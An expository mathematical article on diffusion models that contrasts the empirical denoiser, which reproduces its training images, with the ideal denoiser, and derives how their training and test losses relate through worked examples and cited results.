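# The empirical denoiser and the ideal denoiser in diffusion models, and the gap between their test losses

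## Denoising, its loss, and the two best possible denoisers

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that starts from a collection of examples, usually images, and produces new ones that resemble them. In training, a neural network receives examples with random noise added, and an optimiser adjusts the network until it estimates the clean originals well. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) lists images, video, proteins, molecules and physical fields among the data that researchers now model with diffusion models or their close relatives.

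A denoiser is a function that takes a noisy example and returns an estimate of the clean one. We can say exactly which denoiser is best, but the answer depends on what the examples are. The *ideal denoiser* is the best one for everything the data source could produce, and the *empirical denoiser* is the best one for the particular examples in a training set. Sampling with the ideal denoiser gives new images, while sampling with the empirical denoiser gives back the training set.

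### Adding noise and estimating what was underneath

Let $x$ be a clean example, written as a list of $d$ numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs that recurs throughout this literature, an image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d$ = 3,072. A noisy copy is

$$y = x + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $z$ is a list of $d$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The number $\sigma$ is the noise level, the standard deviation of the added noise. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, take the data to have a standard deviation of 0.5 and let $\sigma$ run from 0.002 to 80. At the bottom of that range the noise is invisible. At the top it is 160 times as large as the variation in the images, and $y$ is practically pure noise.

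If clean examples follow a distribution $p$, their noisy copies follow a blurred version of it,

$$p_\sigma(y) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(y;\, x, \sigma^2 I)\, dx .$$

The denoising loss of a denoiser $D$ at noise level $\sigma$ is the mean squared error of its estimate,

$$L_\sigma(D) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| D(x + \sigma z,\ \sigma) - x \big\|^2 ,$$

with the average $\mathbb{E}$ running over both the examples and the noise. One network usually serves all noise levels and receives $\sigma$ as a second input. Each training step draws an example, a noise level and fresh noise, then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the squared error. Karras and colleagues draw the logarithm of $\sigma$ from a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2, so about two thirds of the draws fall between 0.09 and 1.

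How often each noise level is sampled and how heavily its error is weighted affect a network of limited size, but not the exact minimiser, because a function that can take any shape can minimise the error at each $\sigma$ separately. The analysis can therefore treat one noise level at a time, and the formulas omit the argument $\sigma$ where it is obvious.

### The best estimate is an average

Many different clean examples could have produced a given $y$. Some are more probable sources than others, and their probabilities given $y$ form the posterior distribution of $x$. Let $m(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$ be its mean. For any estimate $D(y)$,

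$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|D(y) - x\|^2 \,\big|\, y\big] = \|D(y) - m(y)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - m(y)\|^2 \,\big|\, y\big],$$

because the cross term contains the factor $\mathbb{E}[m(y) - x \mid y]$, which is zero. The last term does not involve $D$, and the term before it vanishes only at $D(y) = m(y)$, so the posterior mean is the unique minimiser (up to inputs of probability zero).

By the same identity, the loss of any denoiser $D$, averaged over $y$, exceeds the minimum by exactly the mean squared distance between $D(y)$ and $m(y)$. The minimum is generally above zero because it is the average spread of the clean examples compatible with a noisy one. A low loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the minimum.

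A posterior mean may not look like a real example. If $y$ is so noisy that it could have come from thousands of photographs, the best estimate in squared error is a blurry average of them. Karras and colleagues show this on CIFAR-10, where the loss-minimising reconstruction approaches the average image of the dataset as the noise grows. This is why applying a denoiser once to pure noise gives nothing useful, and generation has to proceed in steps.

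### From a denoiser to a score, and from a score to samples

The steps rest on a link between denoising and the density of noisy data. The score is the gradient of the log density, $\nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y)$. It points in the direction in which noisy data become more common fastest. Tweedie's formula, an old result in statistics, connects it to the posterior mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y).$$

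The proof, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, sketch, amounts to differentiating under the integral. The gradient of $\mathcal{N}(y; x, \sigma^2 I)$ with respect to $y$ is the same Gaussian multiplied by $(x - y)/\sigma^2$. Putting this into the integral for $p_\sigma$ gives

$$\nabla_y\, p_\sigma(y) = p_\sigma(y)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2},$$

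and dividing both sides by $p_\sigma(y)$ gives the formula. Whoever has the best denoiser has the score, and the other way round.

The score also fixes the size of the smallest possible loss. The total noise power $\mathbb{E}\|y - x\|^2 = d\sigma^2$ splits, by the argument of the previous section, into the part the best denoiser removes and the part it leaves behind. By Tweedie's formula the removed part is $\sigma^4\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y)\|^2$, so

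$$\min_D L_\sigma(D) = d\sigma^2 - \sigma^4\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_y \log p_\sigma(y)\|^2 .$$

These ideas are older than diffusion models. In 2005 Hyvärinen showed how to fit a model of the score to examples without computing the density's normalising constant, which is usually intractable. His objective contains derivatives of the model with respect to its inputs, and according to Lai and colleagues, the computation for that term can scale with up to the square of the dimension. In 2011 Vincent avoided the term by adding noise to the examples first. A least-squares fit to a target computed from the clean and noisy examples then recovers the score of the noisy data. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) treats this as an independent discovery of the squared-error method that Tweedie's formula already offered. Karras and colleagues later restated the scheme in terms of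 a denoiser and a noise level, and much of the work on copying uses their notation.

Generation follows a differential equation in which the noise level plays the part of time:

$$\frac{dy}{d\sigma} = \frac{y - D(y, \sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

The program draws a starting point $y = \sigma_{\max} z$ and follows the equation down to a noise level near zero. In the simplest numerical scheme, one step from $\sigma$ to a lower level $\sigma'$ is

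$$y' = \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\, y + \Big(1 - \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\Big)\, D(y, \sigma),$$

so lowering the noise by a tenth moves the image a tenth of the way towards the denoiser's current estimate. At first that estimate is a blur. It sharpens as the noise falls, because fewer and fewer clean images remain compatible with $y$. Karras and colleagues use a more accurate scheme that needs 35 network evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image, and they also describe variants that inject fresh noise along the way.

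Under this equation, if $D$ is the exact posterior mean for some distribution and $y$ follows the noisy version of that distribution at one $\sigma$, then $y$ also follows the noisy version at every lower $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$, the samples therefore follow whichever clean distribution $D$ is the posterior mean for, apart from a small error because the starting noise only approximates the noisy distribution at $\sigma_{\max}$.

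### One formula, two denoisers

If $p$ is the true data distribution, from which both the training examples and new examples are drawn, then $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$ is the ideal denoiser. Nobody can compute it for photographs, because nobody has a formula for their distribution.

Now suppose instead that $p$ puts probability $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training examples, which is the distribution that training actually averages over. The posterior mean is then an average of the training examples, each weighted by the probability that it was the source of $y$. This posterior mean is the empirical denoiser, and it needs no training. Karras and colleagues derive it in closed form and note that it is feasible to compute for small datasets.

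A one-dimensional case shows how far apart the two can be. Let the true distribution be a standard normal, and let the training set consist of just two numbers, −1 and +1. The posterior means work out to

$$D_{\text{ideal}}(y) = \frac{y}{1 + \sigma^2}, \qquad D_{\text{emp}}(y) = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{y}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

At $\sigma = 3$ and $y = 2$ the two denoisers nearly agree, with the ideal denoiser returning 0.20 and the empirical denoiser 0.22. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and $y = 0.5$ they return 0.40 and 0.96. The empirical denoiser's output is now close to the training example +1, although the true distribution gives that value no special weight.

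Sampling makes the difference larger. With the ideal denoiser, the differential equation has the solution $y \propto \sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}$, so sampling shrinks the starting noise by a constant factor, and the results spread over the whole line as a standard normal should. With the empirical denoiser, every positive starting point ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. Both denoisers exactly minimise the same loss, except that the loss is averaged over the true data distribution for the ideal denoiser and over the training points for the empirical one.

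The literature has no settled names for these two denoisers, and "ideal denoiser" is especially ambiguous. Karras and colleagues use it in an appendix for the finite-sample solution, because their $p_{\text{data}}$ stands first for the data distribution in general and then for a finite set of points. In *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023), it means the minimiser over a data distribution, but a "denoiser" there outputs an estimate of the noise. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write "optimal denoiser" and, for the finite training set, "empirical optimal denoiser". Mirafzali and Marinescu write "optimal empirical denoiser", and *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses "empirical posterior mean". Whatever the name, if the expectation in the definition is a sum over $n$ examples,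 the object is the empirical denoiser.

### Training loss and test loss

Any denoiser, whether a formula or a neural network, has two losses at each noise level. Its training loss is the denoising loss on the training examples, averaged over fresh noise. Its test loss is the denoising loss on new examples from the same distribution, which researchers estimate with held-out images. Dodson and colleagues measure both losses this way at fixed $\sigma$ for trained networks and for the empirical denoiser.

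Each pass over the data draws fresh noise, so a network never has to reproduce a fixed list of noisy inputs and their answers. The training loss is an average over all possible noise, and it differs from the loss over the true distribution only because the set of clean examples is finite.

By the result on posterior means, no denoiser has a lower training loss than the empirical denoiser, and no denoiser has a lower test loss than the ideal one. Two differences need separate names. The *train-test gap* of a single denoiser is its test loss minus its own training loss. The *test-loss gap* compares the two exact solutions on new data: the test loss of the empirical denoiser minus that of the ideal denoiser, at the same noise level. The decomposition above turns it into a distance,

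$$L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{emp}}) - L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{ideal}}) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| D_{\text{emp}}(y) - D_{\text{ideal}}(y) \big\|^2,$$

where $y$ runs over noisy copies of new examples. The test-loss gap is never negative, and it is zero only if the two denoisers agree on essentially every noisy input that new data can produce.

Comparing published losses requires some care with units, because many networks predict the noise $z$ or the score, and their authors report the error in that quantity. Given $y$ and $\sigma$, each prediction determines the others, and the squared errors differ by powers of the noise level:

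| What the network predicts | Obtained from the clean estimate $D$ | Squared error, if the clean estimate has error $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean example $x$ | $D$ | $L$ |
| Noise $z$ | $(y - D)/\sigma$ | $L/\sigma^2$ |
| Score | $(D - y)/\sigma^2$ | $L/\sigma^4$ |

Some models also shrink the example while adding noise, $y = \alpha x + s z$ with $\alpha$ below 1. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives the form above with $\sigma = s/\alpha$, which agrees with the factor $s^2/\alpha^2$ that Mirafzali and Marinescu use to convert noise error into clean error. Papers also differ in whether they sum or average the squared error over coordinates, which changes the loss by a factor of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

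The choice of unit cannot change which of two denoisers is better at a single noise level, but it can change how a curve looks and can reverse a ranking that averages over noise levels. Karras and colleagues use noise levels from $\sigma = 0.002$ to $\sigma = 80$. At $\sigma = 80$, a denoiser that always returns the mean image has a clean error of 0.25 per coordinate, the variance of the data, which is about 0.00004 in noise units. At $\sigma = 0.002$, a denoiser that returns its input unchanged has a noise error of 1 per coordinate and a clean error of 0.000004. Differences between denoisers are therefore almost invisible at low noise in a plot of clean error, and at high noise in a plot of noise error. Karras and colleagues use a convention between these two. Their network's output is close to the noise (with the sign reversed) when $\sigma$ is small and close to the rescaled clean image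 when $\sigma$ is large, and they weight the loss so that its typical size before training is the same at every noise level.

### The puzzle

Users of a diffusion model want the ideal denoiser, or something close to it. But the empirical denoiser exactly minimises the training loss, and a sampler that uses it returns training examples. A network that reached this minimum would therefore generate no new images. Mirafzali and Marinescu observe that trained models usually do not reach it.

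Trained networks sometimes come close to the exact minimiser of the loss. Dodson and colleagues trained one network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another of the same kind on 1,000 of those images, then generated 256 images from each. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Copies made up 92.2% of the images from the network trained on the smaller set, and none of those from the other network. The exact minimiser would have copied its training images in both cases, so the loss alone cannot explain the difference.

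It is harder to establish whether a network that does not copy is close to the ideal denoiser, because the ideal denoiser for photographs cannot be calculated. The most suggestive evidence is indirect. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe an experiment in which two networks, trained on separate halves of a large dataset, converged to nearly the same function. Empirical denoisers built from those halves would reproduce different images, so what the networks learned cannot depend much on which examples each one received. Both networks may be approaching the ideal denoiser, but they would also agree if they shared the same error, for instance one caused by their common architecture. A direct test requires data whose true distribution is known, so that the ideal denoiser and its loss can be calculated.

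## How the empirical denoiser works and why it copies its training set

The empirical denoiser's weights depend only on how far the noisy input $y$ lies from each training example, and closer examples count for more.

### Distances, weights and an average

Call the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The computation starts with the squared distance $\|y - x_i\|^2$ from the input to each of them. It then turns the distances into weights,

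$$w_i(y) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^n \exp\!\big(-\|y - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)},$$

and outputs the weighted average

$$D_{\text{emp}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y)\, x_i .$$

By Bayes' rule, these weights are the posterior probabilities of the possible sources of $y$. Before we see $y$, each training example is equally likely to be its source. The density of $y$ given source $x_i$ is a Gaussian centred on $x_i$, and the constants cancel in the division. An image that occurs three times in the training set gets three times the weight.

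This way of making weights, by exponentiating a list of numbers and dividing by the total, is the softmax function. Here it acts on half the squared distances, with a minus sign, and $\sigma^2$ plays the part of a temperature. A high temperature evens the weights out, and a low one concentrates them. The ratio of two weights makes this precise:

$$\ln \frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{\|y - x_j\|^2 - \|y - x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

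At high noise, a typical $y$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ away from every example. But the difference between its squared distances to two examples grows only in proportion to $\sigma$, because only the noise along the line joining them contributes to it. The log ratio of their weights is proportional to this difference divided by $\sigma^2$, so it approaches zero as $\sigma$ grows. Every weight then approaches $1/n$, and the output approaches the mean of the dataset.

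At low noise the opposite happens. For a fixed $y$ the numerator stays the same while $\sigma^2$ shrinks, so the nearest example takes all the weight. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, give a bound. If the nearest example beats every other by more than $\delta^2$ in squared distance, its weight exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\, e^{-\delta^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

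Only exact ties escape. An input equally close to two examples, and further from the rest, goes to their midpoint.

*Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general theorem that covers both denoisers. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the posterior mean at $y$ converges to the nearest point of the distribution's support (roughly, the set of values the distribution can produce), wherever there is a single nearest point. For the empirical denoiser, the support is the training set, so the output converges to the nearest training example. If the true distribution can produce every value, the nearest point to $y$ is $y$ itself, so the ideal denoiser leaves an almost clean input almost unchanged.

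### Two training points

Suppose the training set is again −1 and +1, and the input is $y = 0.2$. The squared distances are 0.64 to +1 and 1.44 to −1. Half their difference is 0.4, so the log of the weight ratio is $0.4/\sigma^2$. The output is the weight on +1 minus the weight on −1. At $\sigma = 1$ the weights are 0.5987 and 0.4013, and the output is 0.1974. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the weights are 0.9884 and 0.0116, and the output is 0.9768. For a general input $y$, the log ratio is $2y/\sigma^2$, so the output is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$.

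| Noise level $\sigma$ | Weight on +1 | Empirical denoiser at $y$ = 0.2 | Ideal denoiser at $y$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.664 | 0.160 |
| 0.3 | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.183 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.198 |

As the noise falls, the ideal output rises towards the input, 0.2, while the empirical output rises towards 1. At $\sigma$ = 0.1, an input of 0.2 could come from +1 only through a noise draw of eight standard deviations, which practically never happens. Coming from −1 would take twelve standard deviations, which is less likely still by a factor of $e^{40}$. Because the softmax compares training examples only with one another and has no term for the possibility that $y$ came from somewhere else, it gives +1 nearly all the weight.

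The empirical denoiser is also steep between the two points. Its slope at zero is $1/\sigma^2$, about 11 at $\sigma$ = 0.3, so it maps the inputs −0.2 and 0.2 to −0.977 and 0.977. The ideal denoiser's slope is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which never exceeds 1. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) describes the same sensitivity for images, where a small change in the input can move nearly all the weight from one training example to another when the two compete.

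### Why high dimension makes the weights sharper

The same example extends to $d$ coordinates, with one training point at −1 in every coordinate, the other at +1, and the input at 0.2. Squared distances add up over coordinates, so the log weight ratio becomes $0.4\,d/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 1$, the weight on the nearer point is 0.599 in one dimension, 0.982 in 10 dimensions, and indistinguishable from 1 in 100 dimensions. At the same noise level, the ideal denoiser for a standard normal in $d$ dimensions treats each coordinate separately and returns 0.100 in every one, whatever $d$ is.

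That input was chosen by hand. For a real noisy copy of a training example, $y = x_1 + \sigma z$, and a rival $x_j$ at distance $\Delta$ from $x_1$, expanding the squares gives

$$\ln \frac{w_1}{w_j} = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\, g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The first term favours the true source, and the second is random. Since $\Delta^2$ is a sum over coordinates, the first term grows roughly like $d$ and the second like $\sqrt{d}$. With the training points −1 and +1 in one dimension and $\sigma$ = 1, the two terms are 2 and $2g$, so the wrong point outweighs the right one in about 16% of draws. For two random images with 3,072 coordinates and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each, $\Delta^2$ averages 1,536. At $\sigma$ = 1 the first term is then 768, and the second has a standard deviation of 39. The wrong image therefore almost never outweighs the right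 one, even though the noise in each coordinate is twice as large as the variation between images.

Zhou and colleagues explain the same fact geometrically. When the dimension $d$ is high, the noisy copies of one example lie in a thin shell around it, with a radius of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and a thickness of about $3\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With $d$ = 3,072 and $\sigma$ = 1, the radius is 55 and the thickness is 4.2. A noisy copy of one image is about 68 away from another typical image, well outside that image's shell. As $\sigma$ falls, the shells shrink until nearly every noisy copy lies in only one of them.

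The collapse threshold is the noise level below which the empirical denoiser puts nearly all its weight on one training example. It is lower for a real training set than for two random images, because a real set has many more examples that can receive weight, and some of them are close to each other.

The weights also concentrate when the input is a noisy version of a new image, although no training example is the right answer. Dodson and colleagues built the empirical denoiser from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and applied it to noisy test images. Below $\sigma$ = 0.3, almost every output was a copy of a training image, by the same criterion they used for generated images, even though most of the new image was still visible in the input.

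### Following the sampler to its end

A single denoising step that returns a training example does not yet prove that sampling does. The input changes along the way, and the denoiser's output changes with it. The analysis becomes easier if we measure progress by $s = -\ln \sigma$, which increases as the noise falls. The sampling equation then reads

$$\frac{dy}{ds} = D_{\text{emp}}(y, \sigma) - y ,$$

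so the image always moves towards the denoiser's current output, at a speed equal to the distance between them.

That output is a weighted average of training examples, so it always lies in their convex hull, the set of all such averages. Wan and colleagues show that the distance from $y$ to the hull falls at least in proportion to $\sigma$. A sampler for CIFAR-10 images that starts at $\sigma$ = 80 begins roughly 4,400 units from the images. By $\sigma$ = 0.002, the noise level has fallen by a factor of 40,000, so the sample lies within about 0.11 of the hull. According to Wan and colleagues, the sample moves first toward the mean of the dataset, then toward a cluster of similar examples if the data have clusters, and finally toward one example.

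The last stage is the one that produces copies, and Baptista and colleagues analyse it by dividing space into cells. The cell of $x_i$ contains every point that is closer to $x_i$ than to any other training example. Consider a point inside this cell, a small margin away from its boundary. Once the noise is low enough, the weight bound above makes $D_{\text{emp}}(y)$ almost equal to $x_i$, so the path moves almost straight towards $x_i$. Cells are convex, so this direction leads further into the cell, and the path cannot get out again. From then on the equation is approximately

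$$\frac{dy}{ds} = x_i - y,$$

and its solution approaches $x_i$ with a remaining distance proportional to $\sigma$. Each halving of the noise halves the distance to the training example.

In the two-point example we can follow a path exactly, because in one dimension the sampling equation preserves the fraction of probability to the left of the path. With the empirical denoiser, a path that starts at $y$ = 0.2 when $\sigma$ = 1 reaches 0.36 at $\sigma$ = 0.5, 0.61 at 0.3, 0.87 at 0.1 and 0.987 at 0.01. Towards the end, its distance from +1 is 1.3 times the noise level. With the ideal denoiser, a path from the same start ends at 0.14.

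Some paths do not end at a training point. Baptista and colleagues give an example with two training points in the plane, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A path that starts exactly on the vertical axis keeps both weights at one half, so it stays on the axis and ends at the origin. Their theorem therefore allows paths to end either at training points or on the boundaries between cells. They conjecture that a path started from random noise ends on a boundary with probability zero. In their simulations with 20 training points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution, every path they followed ended at a training point and approached it at the predicted rate.

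Wan and colleagues prove that almost every path converges and that the end points follow exactly the distribution from which the denoiser was derived. For the empirical denoiser, that distribution is the training set, so a path ends at a training example with probability one. If the sampler starts from a high enough noise level, very nearly $1/n$ of the starting noise leads to each of the $n$ training examples, so an image that appears $k$ times in the training set gets a share of very nearly $k/n$. Wan and colleagues connect this larger share to earlier observations that trained models copy duplicated images more often.

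A denoiser that only approximates the exact minimiser can also copy training examples. Wan and colleagues consider a smooth denoiser whose largest distance from the empirical denoiser, over all inputs, goes to zero with the noise level. At low enough noise, a path well inside a cell still converges to that cell's training example. A network can therefore avoid copying only if its difference from the empirical denoiser does not vanish with the noise, or if sampling stops before the noise is gone.

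### A sampler equivalent to kernel density estimation

Stopping early does not help much. Apart from the small error in its starting point, the sampler follows the noisy version of the training set at every noise level. That noisy version is

$$p_\sigma(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{N}(y;\, x_i, \sigma^2 I).$$

In statistics, this formula is called a Gaussian kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate a density from examples by placing a Gaussian bump on each one. The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, is $\sigma$ here.

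Running the sampler with the empirical denoiser from pure noise down to a noise level $\delta$ produces the same distribution as picking a training example at random and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\delta$. The second method creates nothing new. The equivalence also holds for samplers that inject fresh noise along the way, because they have the same distribution at each noise level.

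*A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* (Li, Chen and Li, 2024) proves the equivalence for a sampler of this second, noise-injecting kind and demonstrates it with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The empirical denoiser with early stopping and a kernel density estimate both produced recognisable training images with noise on top. The paper describes these outputs as blurred, which refers to their distribution. Each image looks grainy rather than out of focus.

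The choice of bandwidth shows how poorly kernel density estimation suits images. Scott's rule, a common recipe, sets the bandwidth to the standard deviation of the data times $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. For 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates, that factor is 0.996, so the rule would add about as much noise as there is variation in the images. Li and colleagues used a tenth of that bandwidth, which keeps the images recognisable and makes the copying easy to see.

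### Copying with a small score error

Theorists often judge a diffusion model by its score error, the mean squared difference between the score it uses and the true score. By standard theorems, a small score error means that the distribution of generated examples is close to the true one. Li and colleagues set out to show that a model with this guarantee can still copy its training set. They prove that the empirical denoiser's score error, averaged over noise levels above a fixed minimum, becomes arbitrarily small when the training set is large enough. The standard theorems then imply that its outputs follow nearly the true distribution. But the outputs also follow a kernel density estimate, so each one is a training example plus noise.

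For data from a Gaussian distribution, the sufficient number of training examples in their theorem contains the factor $(2\delta)^{-(d+4)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\delta$ is now the time at which sampling stops. With $d$ = 3,072 and $\delta$ = 0.01, that factor is about $10^{2613}$. In general, even a better estimator would need a very large training set. *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (Wibisono, Wu and Yang, 2024) proves that the best achievable squared error with $n$ examples falls only as $n^{-2/(d+4)}$, up to logarithmic factors, if one assumes little more than a smooth score and thin tails. Halving the error then takes about $2^{(d+4)/2}$ times as many examples.

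At such sizes, "copying" no longer has its usual meaning. The standard theorem measures how close two distributions are by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. One such event is that a sample lies within a certain distance of some training example. If the total variation distance is small, new examples with the same slight noise must fall that close to the training set almost as often as the sampler's outputs do. The training examples then lie so densely that nobody could recognise a single output as a copy from its distance to them. If instead the outputs are visibly copies and new data are not equally close to the training set, the theorem implies that the score error cannot be small.

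The experiments fit this reading. Li and colleagues plot 1,000 generated points in two dimensions, and these cluster tightly around the 100 training points. They also measured the score error separately for training sets of 100 to 2,000 points and found that it falls roughly as $1/n$, so the plot shows the smallest and least accurate case. At any size, the sampler picks one of the $n$ training examples and adds noise to it. Repeated sampling therefore never gives noisy copies of more than $n$ distinct examples, however small the score error, and a bound on the distribution of a single output does not show this.

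### Flow matching has the same solution

Many recent image generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. In its most common form, an input at time $t$ is a mixture $y = (1-t)z + t x$, so $t = 0$ is pure noise and $t = 1$ is a clean example. Gao and Li (2024), in *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?*, derive the velocity that exactly minimises the training loss on a finite set:

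$$v(y, t) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, \frac{x_i - y}{1 - t}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y - t x_i\|^2}{2(1-t)^2}\Big).$$

Dividing the input by $t$ gives $x + \sigma z$ with $\sigma = (1-t)/t$, and the weights become those of the empirical denoiser at that noise level. Flow matching therefore follows the same paths as diffusion on a different scale, so the convergence theorem that Wan and colleagues state for flow matching applies to both. Gao and Li also argue that the exact velocity reproduces the training examples, but Wan and colleagues point out that Gao and Li's proof assumes that the paths converge.

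Gao and Li bound how often the weights are still spread over several examples. If all training examples are at least $M$ apart, the probability that no weight exceeds a chosen level $\tau$ is at most

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \frac{\sigma}{M}\, \ln \frac{\tau (n-1)}{1 - \tau}.$$

This goes to zero with the noise level, but the factor $n(n-1)$, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples, makes it far too pessimistic for a large dataset. Measurements on images show concentration at much higher noise levels. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, Bertrand and colleagues found in 2025 that on CIFAR-10 the exact velocity already points towards a single training image before $t$ = 0.2. In the units used here, that is a noise level above 4, at least eight times the standard deviation that Karras and colleagues assume for image data.

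## The training and test losses of the two denoisers

The empirical denoiser copies its training examples. This costs it nothing on the training set but a great deal on new examples, and anyone who knows the true distribution can calculate how much. Two denoisers and two kinds of data give four losses at each noise level. For the training set −1 and +1 and a standard normal as the true distribution, they are:

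| Denoiser | Training loss, $\sigma$ = 1 | Test loss, $\sigma$ = 1 | Training loss, $\sigma$ = 0.5 | Test loss, $\sigma$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Ideal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The ideal denoiser has the same loss on training examples as on new ones. The empirical denoiser's loss is lower than the ideal denoiser's on the training set and higher on new examples, and both differences grow as the noise level falls from 1 to 0.5.

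Such a table requires data for which the ideal denoiser has a formula. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use mixtures of Gaussians, which are flexible enough to imitate some features of real datasets. For $K$ equally likely clusters with centres $\mu_k$ and variance $s^2$ in every direction, the posterior mean is

$$D(y) = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\, y + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^K w_k(y)\, \mu_k, \qquad w_k \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y-\mu_k\|^2}{2(s^2+\sigma^2)}\Big).$$

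This denoiser becomes the ideal denoiser when it has the true centres and variance, and the empirical denoiser when it has one cluster per training example and $s = 0$. Buchanan and colleagues compare the training losses of denoisers in this family to predict how large a network must be before it copies its training examples.

### What each loss measures

A denoiser's loss equals the smallest possible loss plus the denoiser's mean squared distance from the posterior mean. This holds for any distribution of clean examples, so we can apply it to both the training set and the true distribution.

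Write $\hat p_\sigma$ for the distribution of noisy training examples and $p_\sigma$ for that of noisy new examples. Applied to the training set, where the posterior mean is the empirical denoiser, the identity reads

$$L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D) = L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{emp}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p_\sigma} \|D(y) - D_{\text{emp}}(y)\|^2 .$$

Applied to the true distribution, it reads

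$$L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D) = L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{ideal}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\sigma} \|D(y) - D_{\text{ideal}}(y)\|^2 .$$

A denoiser's training loss measures how far it is from the empirical denoiser, and its test loss measures how far it is from the ideal denoiser. As a network's training loss falls, the network gets closer to the empirical denoiser, on average over noisy training examples. It may also get closer to the ideal denoiser, since an untrained network is far from both.

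Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, use the training-set version of the decomposition and call its two terms irreducible and reducible. They note that the usual decomposition in supervised learning instead measures error around the best predictor for the whole population. In ordinary regression on noisy labels, a model that fits its training labels perfectly also fits their noise. In diffusion training, the empirical denoiser is the best denoiser on the training set, and in high dimension its training error is almost zero.

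The two differences in the table come from substituting the ideal denoiser into the training identity and the empirical denoiser into the test identity. At $\sigma$ = 0.5, the squared distance between the two denoisers averages 0.13 over noisy training examples and 0.23 over noisy new examples. Both averages use the same distance function, but noisy new examples fall more often where the denoisers differ greatly.

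*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) uses these two distances to prove that no denoiser can be close to the minimum loss on both training and test data unless the training set is very large.

### The order of the four losses

Two inequalities hold for every training set, because each denoiser is the exact minimiser on its own kind of data:

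$$L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{emp}}) \le L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{ideal}}), \qquad L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{ideal}}) \le L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{emp}}).$$

To join them, we need to compare the ideal denoiser's training loss with its test loss. The ideal denoiser does not depend on the training set. To it, a training example is just another draw from the true distribution, so its training loss, averaged over all the training sets that might have been drawn, equals its test loss. On average, therefore,

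$$\mathbb{E}\,L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{emp}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{ideal}}) = L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{ideal}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{emp}}).$$

The same argument fails for the empirical denoiser, because it is built from the very examples on which the training loss tests it.

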